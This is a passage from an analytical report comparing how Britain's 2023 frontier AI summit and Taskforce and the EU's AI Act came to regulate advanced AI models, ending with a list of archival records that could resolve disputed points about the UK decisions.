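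The UK government changed its definition of frontier AI for the summit, defining it in a discussion paper as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This is closer to the companies' definition than to GovAI's. GovAI's wording covers only models that could be dangerous, so someone has to judge which models those are. The summit's wording automatically covers the most capable general-purpose models, but could miss a less capable model that gives good advice on making a weapon.

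The government also took only part of what the network offered. It adopted the vocabulary and the testing, and hired some of the authors, but it did not introduce licences or give anyone the power to stop a training run. Those two measures would have required legislation, while the parts it took required money, staff and the companies' cooperation.

Without the network, Britain would very probably still have done something prominent about AI in 2023. It might also have tested models, since NIST offered a precedent and the security services had their own reasons to worry about cyber attacks. But testing would probably have started later and focused more on fraud, bias and hacking, and less on whether a model could escape human control. The network most affected what the government tested for and how quickly it could begin.

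### The European Union took another route

The European Union had begun writing a law on AI before ChatGPT. It went on to pass stricter rules for the most capable models than Britain or the United States did, even though the network had fewer people in Brussels than in London or Washington, which suggests that the network was not essential.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems by their use, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants and hardly any for spam filters. A general-purpose model can do both jobs, and the draft had no category for it. The Berkman Klein Center (2023), a Harvard research centre, described this as a significant hole that became clear after ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament was still debating the law and could fill the hole.

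Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, traces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI back to 2021. The Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation that August. In November, Slovenia, which was chairing the EU's council of member governments, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately, and France developed the idea in 2022. Around the time of ChatGPT's release, the member states agreed that providers of these systems should have some obligations. The Parliament added a separate set of rules for foundation models in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version in December.

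Uuk heads the Future of Life Institute's European policy work and helped shape these provisions, so he has an interest in showing that his employer saw the problem early. But the governments had begun to act before ChatGPT could have influenced them, which supports his account. Even he says that ChatGPT made the gap politically impossible to ignore.

The companies pushed for weaker rules. OpenAI asked for changes to the draft EU law that would exempt its systems from the strict duties, as Weatherbed reported in *OpenAI lobbied the EU to avoid harsher AI regulations*. The final law still requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, report serious incidents and protect them from cyber attacks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

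Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament's way of talking about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, even after ChatGPT's release, according to CAIS (2026), a German internet research centre unrelated to the Center for AI Safety. Their finding complicates the idea that ChatGPT transformed opinion in Brussels. Members of the Parliament had long believed that governments could and should regulate AI, so they could add rules for new models without changing that belief, whereas British ministers had promised to avoid new laws.

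The EU also built its law partly around "general-purpose AI", while Britain organised its summit around "frontier AI", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) call the EU law a hybrid, mostly about product safety but also covering general-purpose models, and question how well officials can enforce it. The Commission chose 60 independent experts to advise it on these models and barred them from having ties to AI companies. Britain had deliberately hired people who had worked with such companies, which gave it testers sooner.

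Belfield's fourth condition may explain part of the difference. In Britain, a few advisers could shape a new body while officials were still deciding what it was for. In Brussels, any proposal on general-purpose models had to survive years of negotiations between the Parliament and 27 governments, but the result was binding.

This comparison can't show what Britain would have done without the network. The EU differed from Britain in several ways at once, and its existing bill may have mattered more than the network's smaller presence. The network was also active in the EU, where the Future of Life Institute was involved from 2021. The EU was part of the wider debate about AI safety too. The Commission's president had quoted the extinction statement in a speech, and the EU had joined the Bletchley Declaration a month before negotiators finished the law. A better comparison would be a country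 that had neither a strong network nor a bill in progress.

### Records that would settle the disputed points

Much of the remaining disagreement is about a few weeks in the spring and summer of 2023, and British officials probably have documents that would resolve it:

- The advice that officials sent to ministers between 24 April and 18 June would show who wanted to turn the Taskforce towards safety, and what reasons they gave.
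- Sunak's diary and his advisers' emails from before 24 May would show whether anyone had suggested a summit before he met the company heads, and whether he had seen a draft of the extinction statement.
- Drafts of the September announcement would show who inserted GovAI's definition, and later drafts would show who replaced it for the summit.
- The companies' emails about access to their models would show what they asked for and what they refused.

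Public records of meetings are poor evidence of influence. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, for example, lists only one meeting between Sunak and Anthropic, and does not show whether advisers exchanged messages or someone passed on a paper.

British departments normally transfer their files to the National Archives after 20 years, so the files on these decisions would arrive in about 2043. A researcher could interview the people involved sooner, but Sunak and TIME's sources disagree about a single meeting, so the researcher would need to question several people separately and check their memories against emails. Nitarshan Rajkumar would be a good first person to interview because he was working for the department as an AI policy adviser in April 2023, when ministers announced the Taskforce.
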